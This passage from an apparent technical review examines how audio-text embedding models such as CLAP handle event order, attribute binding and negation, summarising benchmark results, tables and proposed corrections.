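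Oncescu and colleagues measured the effect on a leading retrieval system with the same kind of audio encoder as LAION-CLAP. They fine-tuned it on each dataset and altered the test captions in two ways. One swapped the sounds and kept the connecting word, so that "birds singing before dog barks" became "dog barks before birds singing". The other kept the sounds in place and changed the word, giving "birds singing after dog barks". Both altered captions give the same wrong order. The researchers also reworded the AudioCaps captions so that "before", "after" and similar expressions occur more evenly, without changing their meaning. The table gives recall at 1 for finding clips from captions that describe an order.

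| Training and test captions | True order | Sounds swapped | Connecting word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps for both | 50.1% | 44.1% | 49.1% |
| AudioCaps for training, reworded for testing | 48.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Reworded for both | 50.7% | 46.8% | 47.0% |
| Clotho for both | 30.8% | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| Synthetic clips for both | 67.2% | 67.4% | 66.9% |

On the original AudioCaps captions, swapping the sounds lowered the score by six points, and changing the connecting word lowered it by only one. If the model had used the meaning of the captions, the two drops would have been about equal. Oncescu and colleagues conclude that it learned, at best, to associate a sound's position in the text with its position in the clip. The second row, where swapping the sounds in the reworded captions made little difference, fits this explanation. Those captions sometimes mention the later sound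 first, so position in the text is a poor guide to order.

Once the model had trained on the reworded captions, both alterations lowered recall by almost four points, as expected if it had begun to use the connecting words. The drop is small, but it suggests that the narrow range of expressions in AudioCaps is part of the problem.

The synthetic dataset, SynCaps, removes the doubts about caption quality. Oncescu and colleagues joined five-second ESC-50 recordings of single sounds in pairs and generated captions by rule, so every caption states the true order. They trained the model on 4,400 of these pairs and tested it on 485 clips made from recordings absent from the training data. Recall was practically the same for true and false captions.

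SynCaps still does little to make a model use order. ESC-50 has 50 kinds of sound, which can form 2,450 ordered pairs. If all pairs were equally likely, only about one test clip in five would have a counterpart with the same two sounds in reverse order. A model could therefore find most of the right clips by their sounds alone, and the training batches would rarely penalise it for ignoring order. The test can detect sensitivity to order, though, as recall on the captions with swapped sounds fell to 41% for a version that Oncescu and colleagues trained with an additional loss.

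### Embedding models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models that still compare single vectors do somewhat better than CLAP. In the order task of ReasonAudio, Zhang and colleagues used 200 queries to search 10,000 clips, each assembled from up to eight sounds. CLAP ranked a correct clip first for 3.5% of the queries. Four recent embedding models built on multimodal language models did so for 16.0% to 24.5%.

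These figures reflect both whether a model finds the right sounds and whether it gets their order right. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues replaced every clip with an accurate written description and searched the descriptions with Qwen3-Embedding, a text model. This model ranked a correct description first for only 65.0% of the order queries. Many of the failures therefore come from errors in recognising sounds, but order is also hard for a model that compares vectors, even when both the query and the description are text.

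The experiment with two clips that both contain the required sounds isolates order better. OmniEmbed-7B, the best of the four models on the order task, chose the clip with the right order for 27 of 40 queries, or 67.5%. Guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time, so its vectors probably carry some information about order. The language model it derives from answered 34 of the 40 correctly when asked directly. Both models scored below 50% on duration, where people scored 97.5%, which is a good reason to test order and duration separately. Zhang and colleagues did not include CLAP in this experiment.

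However, newer contrastive models are not necessarily better at order. MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3, both from 2025, were among the music models that scored near 50% on Cheng and Lerch's MASB-Order test.

### Unnatural captions and rare words

One could object that these tests use unusual wording. CompA-order includes captions such as "A cash register being used prior to a man speaking", and its captions contain 21 different prepositions. Ghosh and colleagues found that even the model they trained to handle order did worse with prepositions it had not encountered in training. In the training data of Wu and colleagues, "before" and "after" each appear in less than 1% of captions, compared with nearly 7% each for "then" and "followed by". Their test of 176 captions might therefore show only that the model never learned the words "before" and "after".

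The objection is partly valid for that test and for parts of CompA-order, but it cannot explain the other results. About 90% of the captions in Wu and colleagues' clause-swapping test use "then" or "followed by", and the standard model still did equally well when the order was wrong. When they added 50,000 synthetic training pairs to make up for the shortage of "before" and "after", the same model scored 51% on the 176 captions. Oncescu and colleagues trained their model on the same kinds of rule-based captions used to test it, and it was still insensitive to order.

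A more practical objection is that people who search for sounds rarely mention order, so a model's insensitivity to it doesn't matter for a query such as "dog barking". In *The language of sound search*, Weck and Font (2024) found that about 9 million Freesound queries averaged 1.8 words. They also asked 94 people to write queries for an imaginary search engine without technical limits. These queries averaged 4.4 words or symbols at first, few were full sentences, and the participants paid little attention to temporal order.

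Weck and Font acknowledge that these habits may partly reflect how Freesound's search works. It returns only sounds whose titles and descriptions contain every word of the query, which discourages long queries. They expect that people would write more if a search engine could use the extra words. The survey also recruited participants through Freesound, and its audio examples came from a collection organised by class of sound, so many of the examples probably had no order of events to describe.

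Order matters for grading generators whenever the prompt specifies it. In RELATE, the collection of generated clips with human ratings, people also judged whether the sounds came in the order the prompt described. Suzuki and colleagues compared these judgments with CLAP scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, and got 0.053 for MS-CLAP and 0.102 for LAION-CLAP. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.10 means that the score and the raters rank two clips the same way in about 55% of cases. Some of that agreement may have nothing to do with order, since a clip that lacks one of the sounds would probably get a low rating for order too. Human-CLAP scores correlated better than LAION-CLAP scores with judgments of whether the sounds were present (0.207 against 0.129), but no better with judgments of order (0.101).

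## Attribute binding: which sound has which property

Attribute binding means linking each sound to the right property, which can be its source, its timbre (bright or distorted, for example), its role in a piece of music or its direction. In "A baby laughs while a woman cries", an example from Kuan and colleagues, the property is the source. Swapping the baby and the woman gives "A woman laughs while a baby cries", which mentions the same people and sounds but changes who makes which sound. The sounds overlap in both captions, so the captions don't differ in event order.

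To choose between such captions, a model has to recognise the properties and link each one to the right sound. It might detect a guitar, a piano and distortion in a recording without identifying which instrument is distorted. A wrong choice alone doesn't show whether recognition or binding failed.

In *Spatial-CLAP*, Seki, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) tested attribute binding with stereo sound. They placed AudioCaps recordings in simulated rooms, each in one of five directions, and added the directions to the captions. They also rebuilt an earlier stereo version of CLAP, which encodes the content of a sound separately from its direction and learns from one sound at a time. Given a single sound, this model picked the right direction 96.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given two sounds, it had to choose between the correct caption and one with the directions swapped, and it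 did no better than guessing, with 48.8% correct. A text prior could hardly have helped, because the directions were simulated and so neither caption was more typical.

The separation isn't perfect, because the model was also much worse at recognising which directions were present when there were two sounds (22.4%). But Seki and colleagues trained their own model on mixtures of two sounds, and it chose the correct caption 81.7% of the time. A single vector per clip can therefore encode which sound came from which direction.

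### CompA-attribute

Ordinary CLAP models take single-channel audio and can't detect direction, so tests of binding use other properties. Each of the 200 attribute items in CompA has two captions with the same words and a clip for each caption. The table combines the original results from Ghosh and colleagues with Kuan and colleagues' 2026 results for five LAION-CLAP checkpoints.

| | Text score | Audio score | Group score |
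|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.3% | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| Random similarities | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| MS-CLAP (2022 model), original test | 33.3% | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| LAION-CLAP, original test | 34.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| LAION-CLAP, five checkpoints, 2026 | 31.0–37.1% | 5.6–17.3% | 4.1–11.2% |

Most of the text scores are above the range that random similarities would plausibly give on 200 items (about 19% to 31%). This is still poor evidence of binding, because even a model that is insensitive to binding can have a text score of up to 50% on items with two pairs. The audio and group scores are all below chance, as they were for order.

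Kuan and colleagues conclude that binding is harder than order. Their results support this for audio-language models, but all five CLAP checkpoints have higher text and group scores on the attribute items than on the order items. These scores don't show that CLAP is better at binding than at order, because a quarter of the order items have three pairs, which makes them harder to pass by luck, and an insensitive model's scores also depend on how much the clips in an item differ.

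CompA-attribute covers a fairly narrow range of properties. By the annotators' count, about two-thirds of its sounds are speech or other human sounds, so many items depend on who is speaking, crying or cheering. A model could solve some of these without much binding, because a crying baby is itself a familiar category of sound. Other captions are odd. One item contrasts "A music box plays a tune and a clock ticks" with "A music box ticks a tune and a clock plays", and a model that always prefers the plausible caption will fail it. Another swaps "siren" and "noise" between the police and the town, a difference that may be hard to hear. Such items probably help explain why people score lower here than on order.

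Some of the audio is also synthetic. Ghosh and colleagues state that over 90% of all the audio in CompA is real, so fewer than 130 of the 400 attribute clips can be synthetic.

If the annotators used the WavJourney system only when they found no real match, as described in the benchmark's appendix, a synthetic clip would usually be paired with a real one. The two would differ in sound quality as well as in their attributes. Either clip could score higher with both captions because of sound quality alone, which could lower the audio score without affecting binding. The generated clips may also match their captions less clearly than real recordings do. Ghosh and colleagues checked them by hand, but they also found that the generators of the time, including WavJourney, struggled with scenes of several sounds.

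### The Music Attribute-Swap Benchmark

Cheng and Lerch avoid synthetic audio in the main part of their Music Attribute-Swap Benchmark (MASB). It has 400 unmodified ten-second excerpts from Creative Commons music, each with two named instruments. A trained annotator described one property of each excerpt:

| Property | Excerpts | First caption format | Second caption format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 140 | "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" | "the guitar sounds distorted while the piano is clean" |
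| Lead role | 123 | "the guitar plays the melody while the piano accompanies" | "the guitar leads with the tune as the piano backs it" |
| Order of entry | 137 | "the guitar enters before the piano" | "first the guitar comes in, then the piano" |

Exchanging the names of the instruments turns each correct caption into a wrong one with the same words. This gives 800 pairs of captions, and a model gets a pair right if the recording has a higher similarity to the correct caption. Cheng and Lerch tested the music checkpoint of LAION-CLAP, the 2023 version of MS-CLAP, MuQ-MuLan and CLaMP 3. Averaged over the three properties, their accuracies ranged from 43.1% to 51.9%, where guessing would give 50%. (Qwen2-Audio did better, but largely by choosing the more plausible caption.)

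No contrastive model was reliably above chance on timbre. This may be partly a failure of recognition, because a model that barely recognises a bright sound can't tell which of two instruments is bright. In *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?*, Deng, Pardo and Pappas (2025) used recordings of 61 instruments that 34 musically trained listeners had rated on 16 qualities, such as bright and raspy. They correlated the ratings for each quality with the similarity between the recordings and the word for that quality. The average correlation was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, 0.027 for MS-CLAP and −0.011 for MuQ-MuLan.

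The models do respond to timbre, though. In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues applied audio effects that people associate with particular words. As an effect got stronger, the recording tended to move closer to the word in 72% to 78% of cases for the same three models, and "distorted" was among the words with the best results. CLAP's audio vectors also contain a good deal of information about such properties. In *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations*, Chen, Steers and colleagues (2026) could predict these vectors from the timbre, pitch, repetition rate and loudness of each source in a synthetic mix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The link between the vectors and words seems weaker. In *I can listen but cannot read*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2024) found that even for recognising instruments, the problems of music-text models lie more in the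 text encoder or the shared space than in the audio encoder.

Testing one instrument at a time would help show whether binding is the problem. If a model can match a lone distorted guitar to "a distorted guitar" rather than "a clean guitar", but fails once a piano is added, binding is the likelier cause. *Auto-Comp* (2026) includes a check of this kind for image models. The best models did well when a picture contained a single object and the wrong caption changed the object or its colour, so their poor results with several objects point to binding. Cheng and Lerch report no such check.

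Another weakness of the timbre captions is that the two adjectives for a recording always differ but need not be opposites. If the annotator called a guitar warm and a piano clean, "a clean guitar and a warm piano" might also be a fair description. A single annotator made all these judgments, and there are no scores from other listeners to show how well people can do. Still, annotation errors alone are unlikely to explain the overall result, because a model that bound attributes perfectly would score near 50% only if almost half the annotations were wrong.

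### Results on both sides of chance

Lead role produced the oddest results. MuQ-MuLan chose the correct caption 64.2% of the time and MS-CLAP 63.0%, both reliably above chance, but CLaMP 3 did so only 33.7% of the time. On order of entry, MuQ-MuLan fell to 38.3%. Accuracy far below 50% is as informative as accuracy far above it, because a model that ignored the difference between the captions and chose at random would score close to 50%. These models' scores must therefore respond to something correlated with the property.

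One possible explanation is the order in which a caption names the instruments. In both formats for lead role, the correct caption names the lead first and the wrong one names it second. In both formats for order of entry, the correct caption starts with the instrument that enters first. A model could therefore score well above or below 50% because of the position of an instrument's name in the caption, without linking the instrument to its role.

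Image models have biases that could produce this effect. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) compared captions listing four objects with captions naming only one. Across seven versions of CLIP and similar models, the four-object caption was closest to the caption for its first object in 44% to 71% of cases, compared with 25% if all four objects had equal weight. Similarly, in pictures of several objects, the largest one dominated the image vector. But two text encoders trained without images favoured the last object, so the direction of the bias can vary.

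If MuQ-MuLan gives more weight to the first instrument in a caption, and the lead dominates its audio vector, it would tend to give higher scores to captions that mention the lead first, which are the correct ones in the lead-role test. If the lead often joins after the accompaniment has started, the same tendency would favour the wrong caption in the order test. A model that gave more weight to the last instrument would do badly on the lead-role test, as CLaMP 3 did. This explanation would fit all the odd results, but nobody has tested it on these models.

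A third caption, "The piano accompanies while the guitar plays the melody", would make the test possible. It means the same as the correct caption but mentions the lead instrument second. A model would score it like the wrong caption if its scores depended on the guitar's position in the sentence, and like the correct one if they depended on the guitar's role.

Each recording has two captions with the same content in different formats, so the 246 lead-role pairs aren't 246 independent trials. If the result were always the same for both formats, there would in effect be 123 trials, and the 95% interval around MS-CLAP's 63.0% would run from about 54% to 72%. The result would still be above chance, but with less certainty.

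### How far a swap moves the caption's vector

These choices depend on small differences between caption vectors. Cheng and Lerch found that, in all four models, a swap moved the vector by a median of at most 0.030, while a paraphrase made from a fixed list of synonyms moved it by at least 0.062. Rewording a caption without changing its meaning therefore moved the vector at least twice as far as a swap that changed the meaning.

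CLIP shows a similar pattern. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) found that paraphrasing a query or using synonyms left very little overlap between the old and new search results. Shuffling the query's words had less effect than keeping only its nouns.

Cheng and Lerch conclude that the failure is already present in the text vector, before any comparison with audio. The distances make that plausible but don't prove it. A swapped caption should be fairly close to the original, because both describe music with the same two instruments, and there is no obvious standard for how close is too close. A short distance also doesn't mean that the vector has lost which instrument has which property. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), each of CLIP's encoders retains which colour belongs to which object, but comparisons between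 pictures and captions fail to use that information.

### Two mixes of the same song

All the results so far from MASB come from changing the captions and leaving the recordings alone. Cheng and Lerch chose this approach because giving an instrument a new timbre or role would probably change other things in the recording too. Order of entry is easier to change, and for this property they made MASB-Order, the set of 300 pairs of mixes in which one of two instruments is silent for the first five seconds. Each model makes 600 choices:

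| Model | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 50.8% | 46.8–54.8% |
| MS-CLAP | 53.8% | 49.8–57.8% |
| MuQ-MuLan | 49.7% | 45.7–53.7% |
| CLaMP 3 | 52.7% | 48.7–56.6% |

None of the four models is reliably above chance, and the intervals rule out all but a slight ability. MuQ-MuLan's score rose from 38.3% on real recordings to 49.7% here. This change would be expected if its earlier preference came from something other than order, such as which instrument was more prominent, because each instrument now enters first in one of the two mixes.

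Because of the silence, the instrument that enters first is also heard for five seconds longer. A model that favored captions starting with the more prominent instrument could therefore have scored above 50% without encoding the meaning of "before", but the models didn't benefit from this shortcut either.

Muting part of a track can make an instrument come in mid-phrase, and the models' training data may contain little music like that. All the captions use the form "A enters before B", so the test provides little evidence about other ways of describing the same order. More importantly for binding, the mixes vary only the order of entry, so the evidence on timbre and lead role still comes from swapped captions of ordinary recordings, where a bias toward one caption can raise or lower the score.

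## Negation: sounds that should be absent

In "rain without thunder", thunder is the denied sound, meaning that the caption mentions it but it must be absent from the clip. Leaving thunder out of the caption doesn't rule it out, because people who write captions don't list everything they hear. "Rain" therefore fits a recording of a thunderstorm as well as one of steady drizzle, while "rain without thunder" fits only the drizzle. Any clip that fits "rain without thunder" also fits "rain", so adding an exclusion can only reduce the number of matching clips. A single clap of thunder anywhere in the clip makes "without thunder" false.

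The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. In "rain without thunder or wind", the negation applies to both thunder and wind, but in "rain without thunder but with wind" it applies only to thunder. "Thunder without rain" has the same words as "rain without thunder", but the negation applies to rain instead. Scope can be ambiguous. "Everybody didn't leave", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could mean that nobody left or that some people stayed. Tests of CLAP use simpler sentences, usually with a single negated sound.

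Captions rarely mention what is missing. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found negation terms in only about 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of web images with text. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) examined the COCO image set, in which five people described each picture. Of the pictures with a negation in any description, 72% had one in only one of the five. If audio captions are similar, a caption that mentions thunder nearly always comes with a clip that contains thunder.

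### How NegEval-Audio finds absent sounds

The main audio test of negation derives from one for images. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues introduced NegBench, which tests retrieval using queries that exclude something and includes multiple-choice questions about what a picture does and doesn't contain. On one set of pictures, CLIP answered 82% of the questions correctly when the right option named things that were present, and 3% when the right option correctly described something as absent. The researchers called this affirmation bias, because CLIP treated the mention of a thing as evidence that it was present, even when the caption described it as absent.

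Kuan and Lee adapted both tests to sound in July 2026. Their benchmark, NegEval-Audio, uses existing clips from AudioCaps and Clotho. They used a language model to list the sounds in each clip's caption, then generate others that would be plausible in the same scene. For a dog barking in the rain, these might include speech, a passing car or thunder. Random sounds would make unrealistic exclusions, since people have no need to exclude a sound they wouldn't expect in the scene.

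A caption may omit speech that is in the clip, so the proposals need checking against the audio. Kuan and Lee asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a language model that accepts audio, whether each clip contained each proposed sound, and kept only the sounds it classified as absent. A human annotator then checked 460 of these sounds across 200 clips and confirmed that 445 (96.7%) were absent. The remaining 3.3% may be false exclusions, but these are far too few to explain the results below. Kuan and Lee only asked the model whether a sound was present, so it never had to interpret a negation.

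### Retrieval with an exclusion added

For the retrieval test, Kuan and Lee added one absent sound to each original caption and had a language model smooth the wording. "A dog barking while rain is falling" might become "A dog barking while rain is falling, with no human speech". The clips and the correct answers stayed the same. They tested five LAION-CLAP checkpoints, two versions of M2D-CLAP, and WAVE-7B, an embedding model derived from a multimodal language model. The table gives recall at 1.

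| | AudioCaps, original | AudioCaps, with exclusion | Clotho, original | Clotho, with exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, average of five | 33.1% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| M2D-CLAP, 2024 | 22.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| M2D-CLAP, 2025 | 40.9% | 29.9% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| WAVE-7B | 44.0% | 39.6% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Average of all eight | 34.1% | 26.1% | 16.1% | 14.4% |

Every model lost recall on AudioCaps. The drop on Clotho was smaller, and one LAION-CLAP checkpoint even improved slightly, from 15.3% to 16.1%.

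In this test, the original caption still identifies the clip as well as it did before. A program that deleted the added "with no" phrase would lose almost nothing, even though it would ignore the exclusion. The drop therefore shows that the added words did harm, but not how.

Mentioning speech may lower recall by pulling the query towards clips with speech. Recall may also fall because the queries are longer and less like the captions the models trained on. The smoothing step may also have reworded the original description, and rewording alone lowered LAION-CLAP's recall in the tests by Selvakumar and colleagues. Kuan and Lee's retrieval test doesn't control for any of these effects. Adding a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "in a recording that lasts ten seconds", would show how much the extra words lower recall. Replacing "with no human speech" with "with human speech" would show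 whether "no" has any effect.

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to tests of this kind. Several pictures may satisfy a query with an exclusion, but the benchmark counts only one as correct, so recall can be low even for a model that understands the query. The same is true of audio clips, but this problem can't easily explain the drop, because adding an exclusion reduces the number of other clips that fit the query.

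### Removing the exclusion, and shuffling it

A second audio test gives each query a specific forbidden clip. In *Omni-Embed-Audio*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2026) paired 1,581 target clips with similar-sounding clips that have different captions. A language model wrote queries that describe the target and exclude something in the forbidden clip, such as "Heavy rain and wind on metal surfaces without thunder or engine noise". The researchers measured how many places the forbidden clip ranked below the target, on average. They repeated the test after deleting the exclusion, and again after shuffling all the words of the full query. Their own model, OEA, derives from a multimodal language model.

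| | Full query | Exclusion deleted | Full query, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 31.1 places | 50.6 | −4.8 |
| M2D-CLAP | 17.0 | 52.8 | −6.8 |
| OEA | 22.5 | 55.2 | −7.2 |

The forbidden clip ranked further below the target when the query did not mention what to exclude. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the exclusion naming the content the user wants to avoid. Their test doesn't rule out an effect of query length either, because deleting the exclusion also shortens the query, and any query that ranks clips less accurately would tend to bring the target and the forbidden clip closer together. Under either explanation, someone searching a library with these models would do better to leave the exclusion out of the query and check the results for thunder afterwards.

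The shuffled queries suggest that CLAP does more than match keywords. Shuffling kept every word, including "without", but moved the forbidden clip slightly above the target on average. Shuffling queries that had no exclusion did not harm the rankings in this way. Yoo and colleagues conclude that the text encoders use sentence structure to handle exclusions.

A simpher explanation is possible.

The queries usually name the wanted sounds first and the excluded ones last. An encoder that gives more weight to the start of a sentence, as several image models do, would favour the target without using the meaning of "without", and shuffling the query would remove that advantage. Either putting the exclusion first, as in "Without thunder or engine noise, heavy rain and wind on metal surfaces", or deleting only the word "without" would distinguish this effect of position from use of the word's meaning.

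### Why a keyword matcher scores near zero

In Kuan and Lee's multiple-choice test, each clip comes with four descriptions, and the model picks the one with the highest similarity to the audio. The questions differ in what the correct option does:

| Correct option | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| Names only sounds that are present | 67.4–85.4% | 41.1–75.0% |
| Denies a sound that is absent | 0.2–1.1% | 1.9–7.1% |
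| Does both | 14.0–51.3% | 19.7–49.9% |

Random guessing would score 25% on every kind of question. On the second kind, the models scored far below that.

An invented item shows how this can happen. The clip contains a dog barking in the rain and no speech. Suppose a keyword matcher gives "dog" and "rain" a similarity of 0.40 to this clip and "speech" a similarity of 0.10, then scores each option by averaging over the sounds it names:

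| Option | Sounds named | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no human speech" (correct) | speech | 0.10 |
| "There is no dog barking" | dog | 0.40 |
| "People are speaking, and no dog is barking" | speech, dog | 0.25 |
| "People are speaking, and it is not raining" | speech, rain | 0.25 |

A keyword matcher ranks the correct option last because the only sound that option names is missing from the clip. It does so whenever sounds in the clip score higher than missing sounds, so a matcher that recognises sounds better gets these questions wrong more reliably. This may be why the models scored slightly higher on Clotho, where they were worse at recognising the sounds that were present.

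When the correct option names some sounds and denies others, the matcher has less information to separate it from the alternatives. "A dog is barking while rain is falling, with no human speech present" and the same sentence ending "and human speech can be heard" name the same three sounds, so the matcher scores them equally. If the other two options are sometimes easy to reject, accuracy should fall between chance and 50%, and most of the models are in or near that range.

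On AudioCaps, WAVE-7B's accuracy was 78.3% on questions about present sounds, 0.9% on denied sounds and 51.3% on the combination. The average of the three is 43.5%, which could be mistaken for a modest ability to handle negation.

### "With thunder" and "with no thunder"

Kuan and Lee also ran a controlled experiment that avoids most of the problems with the retrieval test. They joined two ESC-50 recordings into a ten-second clip, then made two versions by mixing a different third sound into each. One version contains the sound to be denied, called Y. The other contains a substitute from the same broad category and of similar loudness, mixed in at the same point and volume. They made 1,000 pairs. Because they mixed the audio themselves, they knew which sounds each clip contained.

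Each pair has a query, "P, with no Y", and a counterpart, "P, with Y", where P stands for the first two sounds. The two differ by one word, so the difference in length can hardly matter.

The first measurement uses only text. Cosine similarities between captions are hard to interpret on their own, so Kuan and Lee put them on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrelated query marks 0, and a paraphrase marks 1. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but reverses the order of the first two sounds and replaces "no" with "without". If $q$ is the vector of the negated query, its affinity to the counterpart is

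$$\frac{s(q,\text{with Y})-s(q,\text{unrelated})}{s(q,\text{paraphrase})-s(q,\text{unrelated})}$$

If the similarities were 0.84, 0.20 and 0.80, for example, the affinity would be 0.64 / 0.60, or 1.07. The five LAION-CLAP checkpoints did average 1.07, which means the opposite statement was slightly closer to the query than a paraphrase with the same meaning. The figure depends on the paraphrase, which changes more words than removing "no" does. A paraphrase that changed fewer words would probably lower it.

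In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on the paraphrase, changing "with no Y" to "with Y" moved the vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the wanted sounds with another. For WAVE-7B, it moved the vector 12% as far.

Kuan and Lee also changed which of the three sounds the query denied. The resulting vectors had an average similarity of 0.70 to each other, compared with 0.58 between a query and a version with a replaced sound. They conclude that CLAP represents which sounds a query mentions more strongly than which one it denies. But by these figures, moving the negation shifted the vector about 70% as far as replacing a sound did, and much farther than removing the negation did. Part of this shift may come from word order, since denying a different sound normally means rearranging the sentence.

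The last measurement brings in the audio. For each query, Kuan and Lee subtracted its similarity to the clip without Y from its similarity to the clip with Y. A model that understood the exclusion would give a negative margin for "with no Y":

| | "P, with Y" | "P, with no Y" | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, average of five | +0.072 | +0.018 | 0.76 |
| WAVE-7B | +0.022 | +0.016 | 0.94 |

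Both margins are positive, so the clip that contains Y scores higher even when the query excludes Y. If the score were used to evaluate a generator, adding thunder to a clip of rain could raise the score for "rain without thunder".

In LAION-CLAP, adding the word "no" removed three-quarters of the preference for the forbidden sound, although it moved the text vector only slightly. In WAVE-7B, it removed about a quarter. A query that named only P would be a useful baseline, and its margin should be close to zero because Y and the substitute are matched. Kuan and Lee wrote such queries but report no margins for them. If the margin is close to zero, mentioning Y to exclude it is worse than not mentioning it, which agrees with the results of Yoo and colleagues.

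### Subtracting the denied sound

Kuan and Lee then tried to correct the query without retraining the model. They took the vector of the full caption, $e_C$, and subtracted a fraction of the vector of the denied sound, $e_{\text{neg}}$:

$$e^*=e_C-\lambda\,e_{\text{neg}}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 for every model and task. Captions that deny nothing stay the same.

Take the clip of the dog in the rain again, and a model that ignores "no" entirely. It gives "A dog is barking while rain is falling, with no human speech present" and its opposite, "and human speech can be heard", the same vector, with a similarity of, say, 0.42 to the clip. The similarity of "human speech" is 0.10 to the clip and 0.60 to the caption. Subtracting a fifth of the speech vector from the first caption lowers its dot product with the clip to 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.40. It also shortens the caption vector, to

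$$\sqrt{1-2\times0.2\times0.60+0.2^2}\approx0.894$$

The cosine similarity is therefore 0.40 / 0.894, or about 0.447. The correct caption now beats its opposite, which stays at 0.42.

The method fails for the bare statement "There is no human speech". A model that ignores "no" gives this sentence the same vector as "human speech", so subtracting a fifth of that vector shortens it to 80% of its length without changing its direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the score stays at 0.10. Steering can help with such a caption only if the model already gives the denial and the denied sound somewhat different vectors.

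Steering raised WAVE-7B's average multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5% to 54.5% on AudioCaps and from 42.2% to 52.4% on Clotho. The CLAP and M2D-CLAP checkpoints changed much less, by 0.1 to 3.5 points on AudioCaps and −0.7 to 1.6 points on Clotho. Kuan and Lee don't break these results down by question type, so it isn't clear whether WAVE-7B improved on bare denials or mainly on the combined captions.

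In retrieval, average recall at 5 rose by 1.2 points on AudioCaps, only about an eighth of the drop caused by the exclusions. On Clotho it rose by 1.7 points, about two-thirds of a much smaller drop. Kuan and Lee call the retrieval gains marginal and take them as a sign that the problem is deep in the shared space. That reading is reasonable for AudioCaps, but steering has little room to help in this test, because subtracting the speech vector mainly lowers the ranking of clips with speech, and many of the competing clips may contain none.

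Some models do better with a stronger correction. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the 2025 version of M2D-CLAP reached a recall at 5 of 43.5% on Clotho, almost the 43.9% it had without exclusions, though choosing $\lambda$ from test results overstates how well the method would work in practice. If $\lambda$ is too large, the query loses its meaning. At $\lambda$ = 8, WAVE-7B's recall at 5 on AudioCaps was 2.3%, and its multiple-choice accuracy settled at 33.3%, the average for a model that gets every question of one kind right and all the others wrong. The model probably chose an option without a negation every time, since steering doesn't change those options.

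The method also requires knowing which sound the caption says is absent. Kuan and Lee knew this from building the benchmark, but a search engine would have to infer it from the query. *FORTE* (Pal and Rajanala, 2026) translates queries into logical formulas before searching, so "wind without rain" becomes a search for wind that explicitly excludes rain. The evidence that this helps with negation consists of five example queries.

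Image researchers have tried other corrections. Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025) argue in *SpaceVLM* that no single vector can represent a negation. They encode the wanted and unwanted parts of a caption separately, then compute a direction close to the first and away from the second. On COCO, exclusions had lowered CLIP's recall at 5 from 54.8% to 47.9%, and this method raised it to 55.1%. But deleting the exclusions should also bring recall back to about 54.8%, so the result is weak evidence that moving away from the unwanted part helped.

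Sammani and colleagues instead looked for a general direction of negation inside CLIP's text encoder. A simple classifier told negated captions from ordinary ones with at least 99% accuracy. Shifting queries along the direction it learned raised the share of correct top results from 44.9% to 54.3% on a set of short queries. The classifier's accuracy shows that the encoder represents the presence of a negation, which even a bag of words would do, but does not establish whether it represents what the negation applies to.

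### Training music models on negated captions

In *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music*, Vasilakis, Bittner and Pauwels (2026) trained CLAP models from scratch on songs from the Million Song Dataset, with captions that a language model wrote from tags such as "rock" and "guitar". Such tags almost never state what a song lacks, so the researchers added negations to the training in two ways.

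The first adds a negated tag that doesn't apply to the song. "A rock tune with guitar and bass" might become "A rock tune with guitar and bass no drums", and the model learns to match the new caption to the same song. The grammar is rough, but the caption should still be true.

The second makes a false caption by denying every tag that does belong, as in "A not rock tune with no guitar and without bass". An extra term in the loss then pushes the original and negated captions apart. For a batch of $B$ captions with vectors $e_{c_i}$ and negated versions $e_{\bar c_i}$, the total loss is

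$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLAP}}+k\left(1+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos(e_{c_i},e_{\bar c_i})\right)$$

The term in brackets is 2 when each caption has the same vector as its negation and 0 when the two point in opposite directions. The weight $k$ controls how much this term counts compared with matching songs to captions.

Vasilakis and colleagues tested the models on 512 songs, using the original captions, versions with half the tags negated and versions with all of them negated. The altered captions are false, so a good model should no longer retrieve the song for them. With ordinary training, recall at 10 fell only slightly. Training with inserted negated tags made little difference, but adding the extra loss term with $k$ = 0.01 brought recall close to zero for both kinds of false caption.

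They also checked whether a song was closer to the truer of two captions. The ordinary model did no better than guessing. With the extra loss term at the same weight, the model nearly always ranked the original above either false version, but it didn't distinguish half-negated captions from fully negated ones. Combining both methods helped somewhat, and models trained with inserted tags ranked the half-negated caption higher in about 60% of cases. Raising $k$ helped separate originals from negations but made it harder to separate half-negated captions from fully negated ones.

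This slightly reduced recall on ordinary captions. The training data will also include some songs with drums whose captions say "no drums", because taggers often leave out instruments that are present.

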